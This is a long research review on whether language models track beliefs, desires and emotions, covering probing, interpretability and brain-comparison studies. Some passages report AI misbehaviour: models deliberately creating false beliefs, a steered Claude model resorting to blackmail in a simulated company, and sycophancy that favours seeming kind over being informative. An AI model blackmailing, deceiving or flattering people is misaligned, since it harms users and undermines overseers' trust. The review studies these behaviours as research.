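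Success in a game is weak evidence that a model understands its opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who can work or shirk, against a program playing an employer who can inspect or not. They ran the tests between August and October 2025. Instructing a model to predict the employer's choice before making its own raised average payoffs from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But DeepSeek predicted the employer's choices no better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance. Of the three models, only GPT-4.1 did better than chance. Sohail and colleagues credit the instruction with improving the models' reasoning about their opponent, but something else must have helped DeepSeek and Gemini. The instruction may have helped by making them switch between working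 and shirking more often, since groups of players that switched more also tended to earn more.

GPT-5 (August 2025) needed no such instruction. Its payoffs did not differ reliably from those of 67 people, and it outperformed people in a version of rock-paper-scissors by adjusting to how deeply each opponent reasoned. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can give someone a particular belief through actions instead of words. Its published comparisons imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that required creating a false belief, compared with 55% for people, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) and none for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). Deliberately creating a false belief requires acting on an understanding of what someone believes, as well as being able to describe it, so whatever limited the older models on these tasks does not limit every language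 model.

Progress on beliefs may not carry over to desires. In both of Sohail and colleagues' games, the rules specify what each player gains, and false-belief stories make clear that the owner wants the object back. Nobody appears to have repeated Muchovej and colleagues' test of desires on GPT-5 or any later model.

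## How models separate a character's belief from reality

Researchers have also traced the steps inside models that lead from a story like Maxi's to an answer, and for some very simple stories they can now describe most of them.

### Early evidence from probes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, searched for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023). In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. They followed the story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk," and trained probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether it was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group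 of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy.

The researchers then pushed the activity of the most informative heads toward the pattern for false statements that the character believes. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Random pushes had almost no effect, so these heads influence the answers. But a push that merely made the model prefer answers that contradict reality would also raise accuracy on false-belief questions and lower it on true-belief ones.

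Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. As a control, they also trained probes on shuffled answers. These did no better than guessing, which suggests that the real probes were not just fitting noise. Characters' beliefs were easier to read from larger models. They were also easier to read from models with post-training, especially among small models. However, the probes could become less accurate when the researchers changed the prompt but not the story's meaning. Probes also can't show how a model gets from the story to the answer.

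### Following one story through a model

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out such a route, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct (2024), an 80-layer model. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

In this account, the model first labels the people, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a label meaning "first of its kind", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one meaning "second of its kind". The labels are patterns in the model's internal activity, and they stay the same if the names or drinks in the story change.

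The model then binds the labels together by copying those for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where it stores them next to the coffee's own label. It does the same with Bob, the bottle and the beer. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads compare these copies with the labels stored at each drink. The match at "coffee" retrieves the label "second drink", and a further match on that label retrieves the word "coffee", which the model gives as its answer.

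Prakash and colleagues call each of these matching steps a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the owner the other half, so that matching the numbers later locates the coat. This suits a language model, which processes the story before the question and so can't pick out in advance the facts it will need.

To test their account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories. In one pair, the second story introduces Carla first and has her fill the cup with tea, so the right answer about her cup changes from "coffee" to "tea". The researchers copied the model's activity at the last token of the second story into the same place in the original. Doing this after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", and the equivalent change occurred in all 80 pairs they tested. But when they copied activity between layers 34 and 52,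 the model answered "beer".

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts, but beer is the first drink in the original story, as tea is in the second. The model should therefore answer "beer" if the activity at that stage carries the label "first drink" and does not yet specify a drink. Passing along the word "tea", or recalling the answer to a memorized story, would not explain that answer.

Two other swaps support the binding step. The first used a story with the same people, containers and drinks as the original, but with its two sentences in the opposite order, so "beer" carried the labels for second place. When the researchers copied the model's activity at "beer" from this story into the original, and did the same at "coffee", the model's answer switched from coffee to beer, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. In the second swap, they exchanged the labels on the people and containers while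 holding the activity at the drinks fixed, which switched the answer in layers 20 to 34. When they let the activity at the drinks update as well, the answer mostly stayed the same, because both copies of the labels had changed together and still matched.

### When one character can see another

If the question is about what Bob believes the cup contains, neither drink has both of the right labels, and the correct answer is "unknown". The researchers then added a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the correct answer to "coffee". They propose that the model gives this sentence a visibility label and sends a copy of the label to the words of the question. When the two copies match, the model can use information about Carla to answer questions about Bob.

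The researchers tested this by copying activity from a version of the story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not. Replacing the activity at the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer when done in layers 10 to 23. Replacing it at the question changed the answer when done after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both were replaced. This fits the idea that the model compares two copies of a label in those layers, since replacing only one copy would leave them mismatched.

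Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this match retrieves. They suspect it is Carla's ordering label, but they couldn't confirm this with only two characters in the story. They also tried stories with three characters, containers and drinks. Three models, including Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, could answer when no character saw another, but none answered reliably when the story described who could see whom.

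The original two-character procedure appeared in all three models, but it may be less general across kinds of story. In the stories about Noor and similar characters, the researchers found preliminary signs of the same steps, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct encoded the labels in different parts of its activity. A model that builds a separate version of the procedure for each kind of story could give inconsistent answers across settings, as GPT-4o did about fruit and films. Outside researchers can't check whether this explains GPT-4o's answers, because they don't have access to its internal activity.

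The restaurant stories also make the task easier than it looks. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, so the model doesn't have to supply that premise. And Bob and Carla never hold a false belief, since each either knows what a container holds or has no idea. To handle a false belief, a model has to keep what the character thinks is in the container separate from what is actually there.

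### A slot for the value and a router for the question

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models the sentences "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

Steele and colleagues search for a small part of the model's activity that controls its answer. An algorithm adjusts which part to move between two prompts, while the model's parameters stay fixed. If Anna believes the cup is blue in the first prompt and red in the second, moving the right part from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from blue to red. They call the part that carries the color the "value slot."

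They looked for the slot in two kinds of prompt. One kind states the belief, as in Anna's case. The other requires the model to infer it. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. In models without post-training, a slot found with one kind of belief kept 0.74 to 0.97 of its control over the answer when tested on the other kind. A randomly chosen part of the activity had no effect. The models therefore seem to store a belief they have inferred much as they store one the prompt states. Post-training sometimes made this transfer less even. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024), the slot for stated beliefs kept only 0.47 of its control when tested on inferred ones, compared with 0.89 in the other direction.

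"Stated" here means stated in the prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether a model learned to handle either kind of belief from explanations in its training text.

Inferred beliefs involve an extra step. When the researchers changed the story so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases, and two other models did so about as often. When the story stated the beliefs directly, adding a sentence about who saw what left at least 95% of answers unchanged. This test changed the story rather than the model's activity, so it doesn't show where the inference takes place. Steele and colleagues think a visibility lookback makes the inference, but they didn't trace one in their models.

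GPT-4o mini (2024) also sensibly combined what the prompt said a character believed with what she saw. When the prompt stated her belief about an object's color and she then saw someone repaint it, the model gave the new color 91% of the time. When she missed the repainting, it gave the stated color 84% of the time. When the prompt restated her old belief after she had seen the repainting, the model always returned to the stated color, so it was not simply letting visual evidence override the prompt.

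The slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality. A slot found using questions about Anna's belief kept 87% to 95% of its control over the answer when the question was about the real color. Yet in one model, a probe at the color word could perfectly distinguish believed colors from real ones, so that information was present outside the part of the activity that controlled the answer.

The models separate belief from reality at the end of the question, in a part of the activity that Steele and colleagues call the router. Models usually complete "The cup is" with the true color. The researchers took the router from a prompt about someone's belief, with a different object and color, and inserted it at the end of "The cup is". In every case, the models switched to the color Anna believed the cup to be, not the color from the other prompt. So the router carried an instruction to report the belief,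 but no particular color. A different router switched answers from belief to reality, and neither router worked well in place of the other. In one model, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it didn't depend on a single word.

### When the ability appears

Models began answering the questions about Carol reliably somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three models with about 3 billion parameters either relied on the order in which the painters appeared or were generally unreliable, while three with 7 billion answered well in both orders. But only the Qwen family had a model in each group, so differences other than size may also have mattered.

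The way the researchers asked the questions explains part of the jump. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87% on the questions about Carol, whatever the order. Examples did not help it keep Anna's belief apart from the real color. The smaller model could apparently infer a belief from what someone saw, but could not keep track of both that belief and a conflicting fact.

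Post-training had a similar effect on harder questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of these correctly before post-training and 94% after. Even before post-training, the model was right almost every time when a prompt led it through two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Pretraining had therefore produced most of what the model needed, though the prompt had to supply the order of the steps.

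### How specific the machinery is to beliefs

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that models rely on to answer questions about belief. They estimated how much changing each parameter would damage a model's answers, then excluded the parameters that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They set the remaining sensitive parameters to an average value. Changing as few as 0.001% of parameters, or about 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, substantially lowered scores on belief tasks. Changing random parameters did not.

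The altered models also got worse at copying out a passage, and most of them did worse on a test of general knowledge, which counts against the idea that models have a tiny module for theory of mind. The sensitive parameters affect how the model tracks each token's position in the text. Wu and colleagues found no comparable set in models that track position differently, and one of those models improved on belief tasks after the change. Damage to position tracking would plausibly disrupt ordering labels, though Wu and colleagues did not test for them.

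In the story of Bob and Carla, the drinks stay where they are, but in Maxi's story, his mother moves the chocolate. Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied how models handle such changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), using prompts in which objects go into and out of numbered boxes. Probes of CodeLlama-13B (2023) were nearly 90% accurate at telling whether a mentioned object was in the box the question asked about, but less than 30% accurate at identifying which box each object was in. The model apparently keeps no running record of all the boxes, and gathers the relevant facts only when it is asked a question.

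When an object is removed from a box, CodeLlama-13B makes the object's name a less likely answer, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes that earlier tests had missed, and then confirmed them. A model could use the same kind of shortcut in a false-belief story and still answer correctly if the story had only one move.

Other parts of the machinery also handle more than beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* reports that similar attention heads handle outdated photographs and variables in computer code. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a shared router for beliefs, fiction and the past.

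### Whether the interventions create what they find

If an algorithm searches through enough combinations of a model's activity for one that changes the answer, it may find one that works even if the model never uses it that way. Steele and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues, who showed that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow arbitrarily complicated translations between the two.

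As precautions, Steele and colleagues allowed only simple, linear translations, compared each result with that from a random part of the activity, and tested the slots and routers on new items. In their best check, which involved no transfer between prompts, they removed the belief router while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model processed an ordinary question. Its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model was therefore using these parts of its activity before anyone intervened.

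In one of Steele and colleagues' checks, inserting the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the Qwen models' answers. They attribute this to the insertion putting the model into a slightly unusual state. Other interventions, including successful ones, may have the same effect.

Searching too hard is less of a problem for Prakash and colleagues, because their main effects also appeared when they moved all of the activity at a token. But they analyzed only stories that the model answered correctly, so the procedure they found may not describe what the model does when it fails. Both groups used short stories built from a few templates. The stories state plainly what each person did and who saw it, but Dana's colleagues would have to work out for themselves what she knew about the budget.

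### Where the computation could have come from

The experiments suggest that models do more than recall stories or connect particular words with particular answers. Ordering labels work with different names and drinks, and the router works with colors that were not in the prompt it came from, so these computations are reusable, at least within simple stories of the same kind. At least for these models and tasks, the results rule out the version of the inheritance explanation in which a model stores only associations, but they are compatible with the version in which it reasons with premises it learned from explanations.

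A model could learn to match labels from almost any text that involves several people or things, including recipes, contracts and computer code. It would not need explanations of behavior, or even text about minds. The premise that people believe what they have seen is more likely to be inherited. Steele and colleagues' models were given no instruction that Carol would go by the painter she saw, so they had to supply that premise. They could have learned it from explanations such as "She thought the shop was open because she had seen a light", or from stories in which people act on what they have seen.

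The experiments also do not show that people follow these stories the way models do. A reader may distinguish Bob from Carla without numbering them.

The stories also don't require the model to judge what anyone wants. To study that, researchers could write pairs of stories that differ only in what a character wants, and look for a part of the model's internal activity that represents her wish and affects the model's prediction of what she will do. If the model also used that part when it had to infer the wish from her actions, it would have something like a dedicated place for storing motives.

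## Whether the internal mechanism resembles human mind-reading

The right temporoparietal junction, a brain area above and behind the right ear, may be dedicated to thinking about beliefs. This is the area that was less selective in the deaf children who had learned sign language late. The main evidence comes from comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* includes a matched pair of these stories. In one, Julia sees an ice cream van heading for the lake and doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, so she will look for it at the lake. In the other, she photographs the van in front of a pond, and then it moves to the market place. Both stories require the reader to keep track of an old location, but only the first is about what somebody believes.

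In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of 21 adults as they read 12 stories about beliefs and 12 about photographs, drawings or maps. In 18 of the adults, an area near the right temporoparietal junction responded more to the stories about beliefs.

Researchers disagree about how specialized this area is. The psychologist Jason Mitchell points out that a similar area responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve other people. But attention can't be the whole explanation. According to *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, an account based only on attention predicts equal responses to beliefs and photographs, since both require shifting attention from where the van is to where it was. Scholz and colleagues also gave their participants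 an attention task, and found that the response to it peaked 6–10 mm above the response to beliefs. *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind* describes a meta-analysis that supports a compromise, in which the front of the area may serve both attention and theory of mind, and the back only theory of mind.

*False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011) proposes a different explanation. The area becomes less active as people hold more in working memory, and stories about photographs may be harder to hold in mind because people get far less practice with them. The participants in Scholz and colleagues' study did take slightly longer to answer questions about photographs (2.80 seconds) than about beliefs (2.64 seconds).

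Evidence from patients with brain injuries also suggests that the false-belief and false-photograph tasks rely on something in common. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* compared 11 patients on both tasks. Patients with a selective difficulty with false beliefs also had difficulty with false photographs, and patients who managed one task also managed the other. So people may need some general ability to pass the false-belief task, whether or not they also have a specialized one.

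### Beliefs, photographs and Python

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports a similar comparison inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024). In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In another version, she watches him move it. In the photograph stories, a photographer takes a picture either before or after the move. In a third set of prompts, which contains no people or places, a short Python program creates a list called *b* from a list called *a*, then changes an item in *a*. The list *b* keeps the old item if it is a copy, but changes too if it is only a second name for the same list.

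For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, the researchers took its output at the end of one prompt, inserted it at the end of another, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. The heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 29–35 of 48 when the prompts differed in whether Alice's belief was outdated, and mostly in layers 36–46 when they differed only in the correct answer. The model therefore seems to detect whether her belief is outdated before it retrieves the old or new location, much as other models use lookbacks or a router.

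The researchers then tested whether the same heads registered the mismatch in all three tasks. The heads' effects on the belief task correlated at 0.90 with their effects on the code task and at 0.76 with their effects on the photograph task. Their effects on the photograph and code tasks correlated at 0.85. Since only a small share of the heads had much effect on any task, these correlations mean that largely the same few heads were important in all three.

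Two tasks could still use the same heads for different signals. To check, the researchers chose 22 heads that register outdated beliefs and calculated how their output changed between up-to-date and outdated prompts in each task. They then added the change from one task to the heads' output while the model worked on another. The table compares each effect with the effect of adding the task's own change.

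| Answers about | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python variables | 36% | 39% | 100% |

In the first row, signals from photographs shifted the answers by 23.2 logits more than a random signal of the same strength, compared with 20.9 for signals from beliefs and 15.6 for signals from code. Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7, so any of these shifts could reverse a confident answer. The weaker transfer in the other rows suggests that the heads combine a shared signal with something particular to each task. But the researchers fitted and tested each task's own signal on the same prompts, which gave it an advantage over signals from other tasks.

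The shared mismatch signal probably directs the attention of later heads. Removing the difference between false and true beliefs from the model's activity just before 26 of those heads made them attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one. But the model switched its answer to the current location in only 5% of the false-belief stories. Adding the difference to true-belief stories made it choose the old location in 31% of them. The signal therefore can't be the only thing that determines the answer by that stage.

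These results count against the idea that Qwen2.5-14B handles false beliefs mainly with machinery reserved for minds. They don't rule out such machinery, for two reasons. The first is that this study compared false beliefs with true ones, whereas brain researchers compare beliefs with photographs. A head that registered only that a story was about somebody's belief would be equally active in both of Alice's stories, so swapping its output between them would change nothing. The human brain area may behave somewhat similarly. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which its activity reflected what another person believed, whether or not the belief was true, while a mismatch detector's activity would reflect mainly whether the belief was true.

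The second reason is that they swapped activity only at the end of the prompt. By then, the model may already have worked out that Alice could not see the truck move. The photograph stories don't require this step, because the reader needs to know only whether the picture was taken before the move. If any part of the process is specific to minds, working out what someone has seen is a good candidate.

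Some of the transfer may also have a simpler explanation. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the place that comes first, so the shared signal could partly represent "choose the first place". In the code prompts, where the position of the item in question varied, the heads' activity correlated much more strongly with the distinction between a copy and a second name (0.85) than with the position of the answer.

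### Looking for simulation

A mismatch detector is compatible with both theory-theory and simulation theory. Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, looked for signs of simulation in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (both 2024). They used stories like the one about Noor, whose coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk. They reasoned that if a model understands Noor by imagining itself in her place, its activity while reading about her should contain the activity it would have in her place.

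To find out what that activity would be, they had another model rewrite each story in the second person and leave out whatever Noor didn't know. In the new story, you are a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk, and nothing else happens. They also made a version in which you see your coworker swap the milk.

Next they learned a projection, *W*, which is a matrix that converts the model's activity on Noor's story, *x*, into its activity on the second-person version. A successful projection would show only that the two kinds of activity are related. The researchers therefore changed the activity on Noor's story to *x′*, chosen to minimize

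‖*Wx′* − *y*‖² + α‖*x′* − *x*‖²

Here *y* is the activity from the version in which you see the swap. The first term makes the projected activity resemble *y*, while the second keeps *x′* close to the original. If the model works out Noor's belief from an imagined perspective, it should now answer that she thinks the pitcher contains almond milk. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the version in which you don't see the swap. The answer should then stay the same, so any change must come from errors in the projection.

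The net effect is the share of answers that changed in the main test minus the share that changed in the control. Full agreement with simulation theory would make it 1. The highest values were 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, equivalent to eight or nine of the roughly 40 test stories. These figures are probably too high, because each is the best of 176 combinations of layer and α. Most combinations had little or no effect, and some had an effect in the wrong direction.

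The highest values also came late, at layer 75 of 80 in both models. In the closely related Llama model that Prakash and colleagues studied, the end of the prompt already carried the answer itself after layer 56. A change at layer 75 may therefore alter the answer without affecting the process that produced it.

A theory-based mechanism could produce the same result. Suppose the model applies a general rule, that people believe what they last saw, to both "you" and Noor. It would conclude in both cases that the person believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and it could represent the two conclusions similarly. A projection could then link the stories even if the model had never imagined being anyone. The second-person story also may not describe the model's own perspective, since the model has never worked in a coffee shop and may treat "you" as another character.

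The small effects also don't refute simulation theory, because a matrix can capture only linear relations. A better test would look for the kind of mistake that simulation should cause. Researchers could change one of the model's preferences through further training, then tell it plainly that Noor doesn't share that preference. If the model still tended to attribute the preference to her, that would be better evidence that it uses its own decision-making to understand her.

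Telling a model to take someone's perspective can improve its answers. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) made models begin their answers with the title sentence, replacing "Sally" with the relevant character's name. On questions about the mental states of people in conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) improved from 54.9% to 67.5%, compared with 64.0% when it began by saying that it would think step by step. On questions about short narratives, a larger Llama model improved from 73.6% to 80.5% on beliefs but fell from 58.5% to 57.9% on desires.

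The sentence may help by keeping the model focused on the right person. When the researchers replaced the name with "others", the smaller model scored only 29.4% on the conversations, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment measured only answers, so it can't show whether the model simulates anything internally.

### Emotions and the judgments behind them

To explain why Dana slammed the door, her colleagues have to judge what she felt and wanted as well as what she knew. According to appraisal theory in psychology, people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation, including whether they find it pleasant and whom they hold responsible for it. If Dana blames her boss for the loss of her project, she will be angry, whereas she may feel guilty if she blames herself.

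Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for such evaluations inside models. They used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events, with people's reports of what they had felt and how they had evaluated the situation. They trained probes for each kind of evaluation in Llama 3.2 1B (2024) and used them to find directions they could add to or subtract from the model's activity. When they strengthened the signal that someone else was responsible, the model answered "anger" more often. Weakening it produced more answers of "guilt", and strengthening the signal for pleasantness produced more answers of joy and pride.

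These changes worked in layer 9 of the model's 16. In earlier layers their effects made no psychological sense, and in later layers they had no effect. The pattern fits theory-theory fairly well, because the model appears to use general links between how people see a situation and what they feel. But Tak and colleagues caution that the evaluations may only accompany emotions in the model, or even follow from them. For example, the model might first infer that Dana is angry, and only then that she blames her boss.

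A model can name the right emotion without making much use of these links. *CAREBench* (2026) compared how models and people changed their ratings of emotions after researchers altered an evaluation of the situation. Most models changed their ratings as appraisal theory predicts when the alteration concerned whether an event mattered to the person or whether it helped or hindered their goals. But some models that predicted negative emotions reasonably well responded much less to such changes.

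Whether an event hinders someone's goals depends on what they want, so a model that uses this evaluation properly must also estimate those wants. Dana's reaction to the budget meeting would mean something different if she had been hoping to get rid of the project.

### Claude's emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them an emotion vector, a pattern of activity they could look for when the model processed other text.

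The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and no longer feeling pain. When only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the vector for "terrified" becomes more active in the later layers.

Claude also keeps different people's emotions apart. If a text describes two people in different moods and later mentions one of them again, the vector for that person's mood becomes active while the vector for the other person's mood stays low. In conversations, Claude uses one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other person's. It uses the same two sets for any pair of characters, including a user and an AI assistant. The researchers found no convincing evidence of a signal that continuously tracks one character's emotional state. Claude may instead look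 back at earlier parts of the text when it needs that information.

The vectors also affect what Claude does when it writes as the assistant. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that in a simulated company, strengthening the "desperate" vector while weakening the "calm" one made an early version of the model resort to blackmail in 72% of runs, up from 22%. The opposite change reduced the rate to zero. Anthropic, which carried out the research, suggests that it may be natural for models to develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology", a view close to the machinery explanation.

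If Claude uses the same vector to write about desperate characters and to act desperately, that looks like simulation. But in conversation, Claude's vectors for the other person's emotions differ from those for the current speaker's, so the overlap is incomplete. A general idea of what desperate characters do could also explain the blackmail, since Claude may be writing the assistant as one more character. Its use of the same vectors for the assistant and everyone else fits this explanation. Simulation theory requires a self that the model can use to understand others, and these experiments didn't find one.

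The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors represent emotion concepts but don't function as emotions. When people are afraid, their attention narrows and they decide faster, and their brain activity varies from one occasion to another. Claude's vectors are consistent, and Goldenberg and Gross see no sign that they reorganize Claude's processing the way fear reorganizes people's. This objection matters less for reading minds than for having emotions, because Dana's colleagues can recognize her anger without being angry. It would matter more if people recognized anger partly by reproducing it, because a model with only the concept would then be doing something different.

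The concepts could also be inherited from text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that human text already relates fear, anger, joy and shame to one another, and that a model could learn those relations without having emotions of its own. The two main dimensions along which Claude's vectors differ correlate with human ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) emotions are, but Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar arrangement. The blackmail experiment can't show where the concepts came from, because any concept Claude uses to predict text will also affect the text it writes.

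### Weighing honesty against kindness

Emotions are only part of a motive, and people often have several aims at once. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a conflict between such aims. Someone has baked a bad cake and asks an honest friend how it tasted. The models were told how many stars the friend would give the cake, then had to choose the friend's reply from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

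The researchers fitted the models' choices to a formula that psychologists had already fitted to people's:

*P*(reply) ∝ exp[α(*w*₁ × information + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × appearance)]

"Information" measures how well the reply conveys the friend's real opinion, and "kindness" measures how good it is likely to make the baker feel. "Appearance" measures how well the reply shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the friend wants the baker to see. Like Sam's *b*, the number α measures how rational the friend is.

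People who want to be both honest and kind tend to be indirect. They might say that a one-star cake was "not amazing", which conveys the bad news but softens it. One study compared people with models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025. Instructions to be informative or kind changed how much weight the models gave to each goal. These changes were understandable, but much larger than the changes the same instructions produced in people.

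Only the models' weight on information followed the human pattern across the different instructions. People put a weight of 0.62 on appearance when they were trying to be informative and 0.44 when they were trying to be kind. When the models were instructed to be kind, they put more weight on appearance than usual and less on information. Murthy and colleagues see this as a sign of sycophancy, in which a model prioritizes seeming kind over giving the other person anything useful.

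The researchers also followed two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through further training on human or artificial feedback. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama, regardless of the feedback or training method. The researchers suggest that the original model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback. However, both models had already had some post-training, so the difference could have arisen then.

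The formula describes the models' choices, and a model could make the same choices without representing honesty and kindness separately. The fitted weights predicted new choices better than random weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 instead of 0.06, but random weights are a weak baseline. The fitted weights also depend on the assumption that the speaker chooses replies fairly rationally to pursue these three aims. To connect the formula to a model's internal machinery, researchers would need to find activity that corresponds to each weight and show that changing this activity changes the balance between honesty and kindness.

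### Comparing models with brains

Researchers can also compare a model's activity with recordings from people's brains. Aoki and Kawahara cite a 2023 paper in which Mohsen Jamali and colleagues drew a parallel between language models and single neurons in the human brain. Such parallels can show that a brain and a model carry similar information, but we would expect this of any two systems that can answer questions about the same stories, whatever mechanisms they use.

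If a number inside a model and a neuron's firing rate each have a correlation of 0.7 with whether a story involves a false belief, they will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, even if they have nothing else in common. Both might also be responding to something that often accompanies false beliefs, such as a character leaving the room. Researchers often predict brain activity from thousands of a model's numbers at once, which makes a match even easier to find.

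Even within one brain, similar activity doesn't prove that two tasks share a mechanism. Scholz and colleagues found, as Mitchell had, that the area that responded to beliefs also distinguished between two kinds of trial in the attention task. But they had divided the brain into blocks about one-fourteenth the volume of Mitchell's. At this resolution, the parts of the area that responded most to beliefs were not the parts that responded most to attention. They concluded that the two tasks used neighboring groups of neurons, which earlier scans had probably blurred together.

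Disrupting a model and a brain and comparing the resulting mistakes would be more informative. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in language models can teach us about those in brains, but notes that every component of a model is open to inspection. Researchers have far fewer ways to intervene in human brains, so they often rely on injuries. To compare Qwen2.5-14B with the patients who had trouble with both false beliefs and false photographs, researchers could disable its mismatch heads and see whether it lost both abilities but could still say where the truck was now. If it lost only one, it would differ from the patients in an important way, even if its activity closely matched a brain scan.

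## What each explanation implies for learning human values

Suppose Dana's company gives her an AI assistant to look after her interests. It might know that her colleagues will take the slammed door as a sign of anger. It might also know that she cares less about the lost project than about having a say in what she works on. And it might use that knowledge to help her get that say. Value learning means getting a machine to infer what people value so that it can act on those values. It requires knowing how people interpret motives, knowing what they value, and acting on what they value.

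A system can know what people think someone values without knowing what she does value, and it can know what she values without acting in her interest. An assistant that had read every message about Dana would know what her colleagues think she wants, but they could all be wrong. A swindler often knows what his victims value and uses that knowledge against them.

The inheritance and machinery explanations both describe how a model learns about people. Neither implies that the model will act on human values. A model that predicts text well can write a kind letter or a blackmailer's letter, and both require understanding the recipient.

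### What inherited assumptions supply

If language models inherit people's assumptions about motives from text, a system learning human values can ask a model, as Armstrong proposed, for the assumptions it needs to interpret behavior but can't learn from behavior alone. This requires the model's words to keep their meaning in new situations.

But a model that inherits writers' assumptions also inherits their errors. One source of error is rationalization, in which people give a sensible reason for something they did for another reason. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could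 have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior with the same general theories that an onlooker would use. If so, a person's account and an onlooker's account can contain the same mistake. For example, a shopper might write that she chose a pair of stockings for their quality, and a friend who watched her might write the same. The two accounts would agree in a model's training data, although neither writer had any evidence about the real cause.

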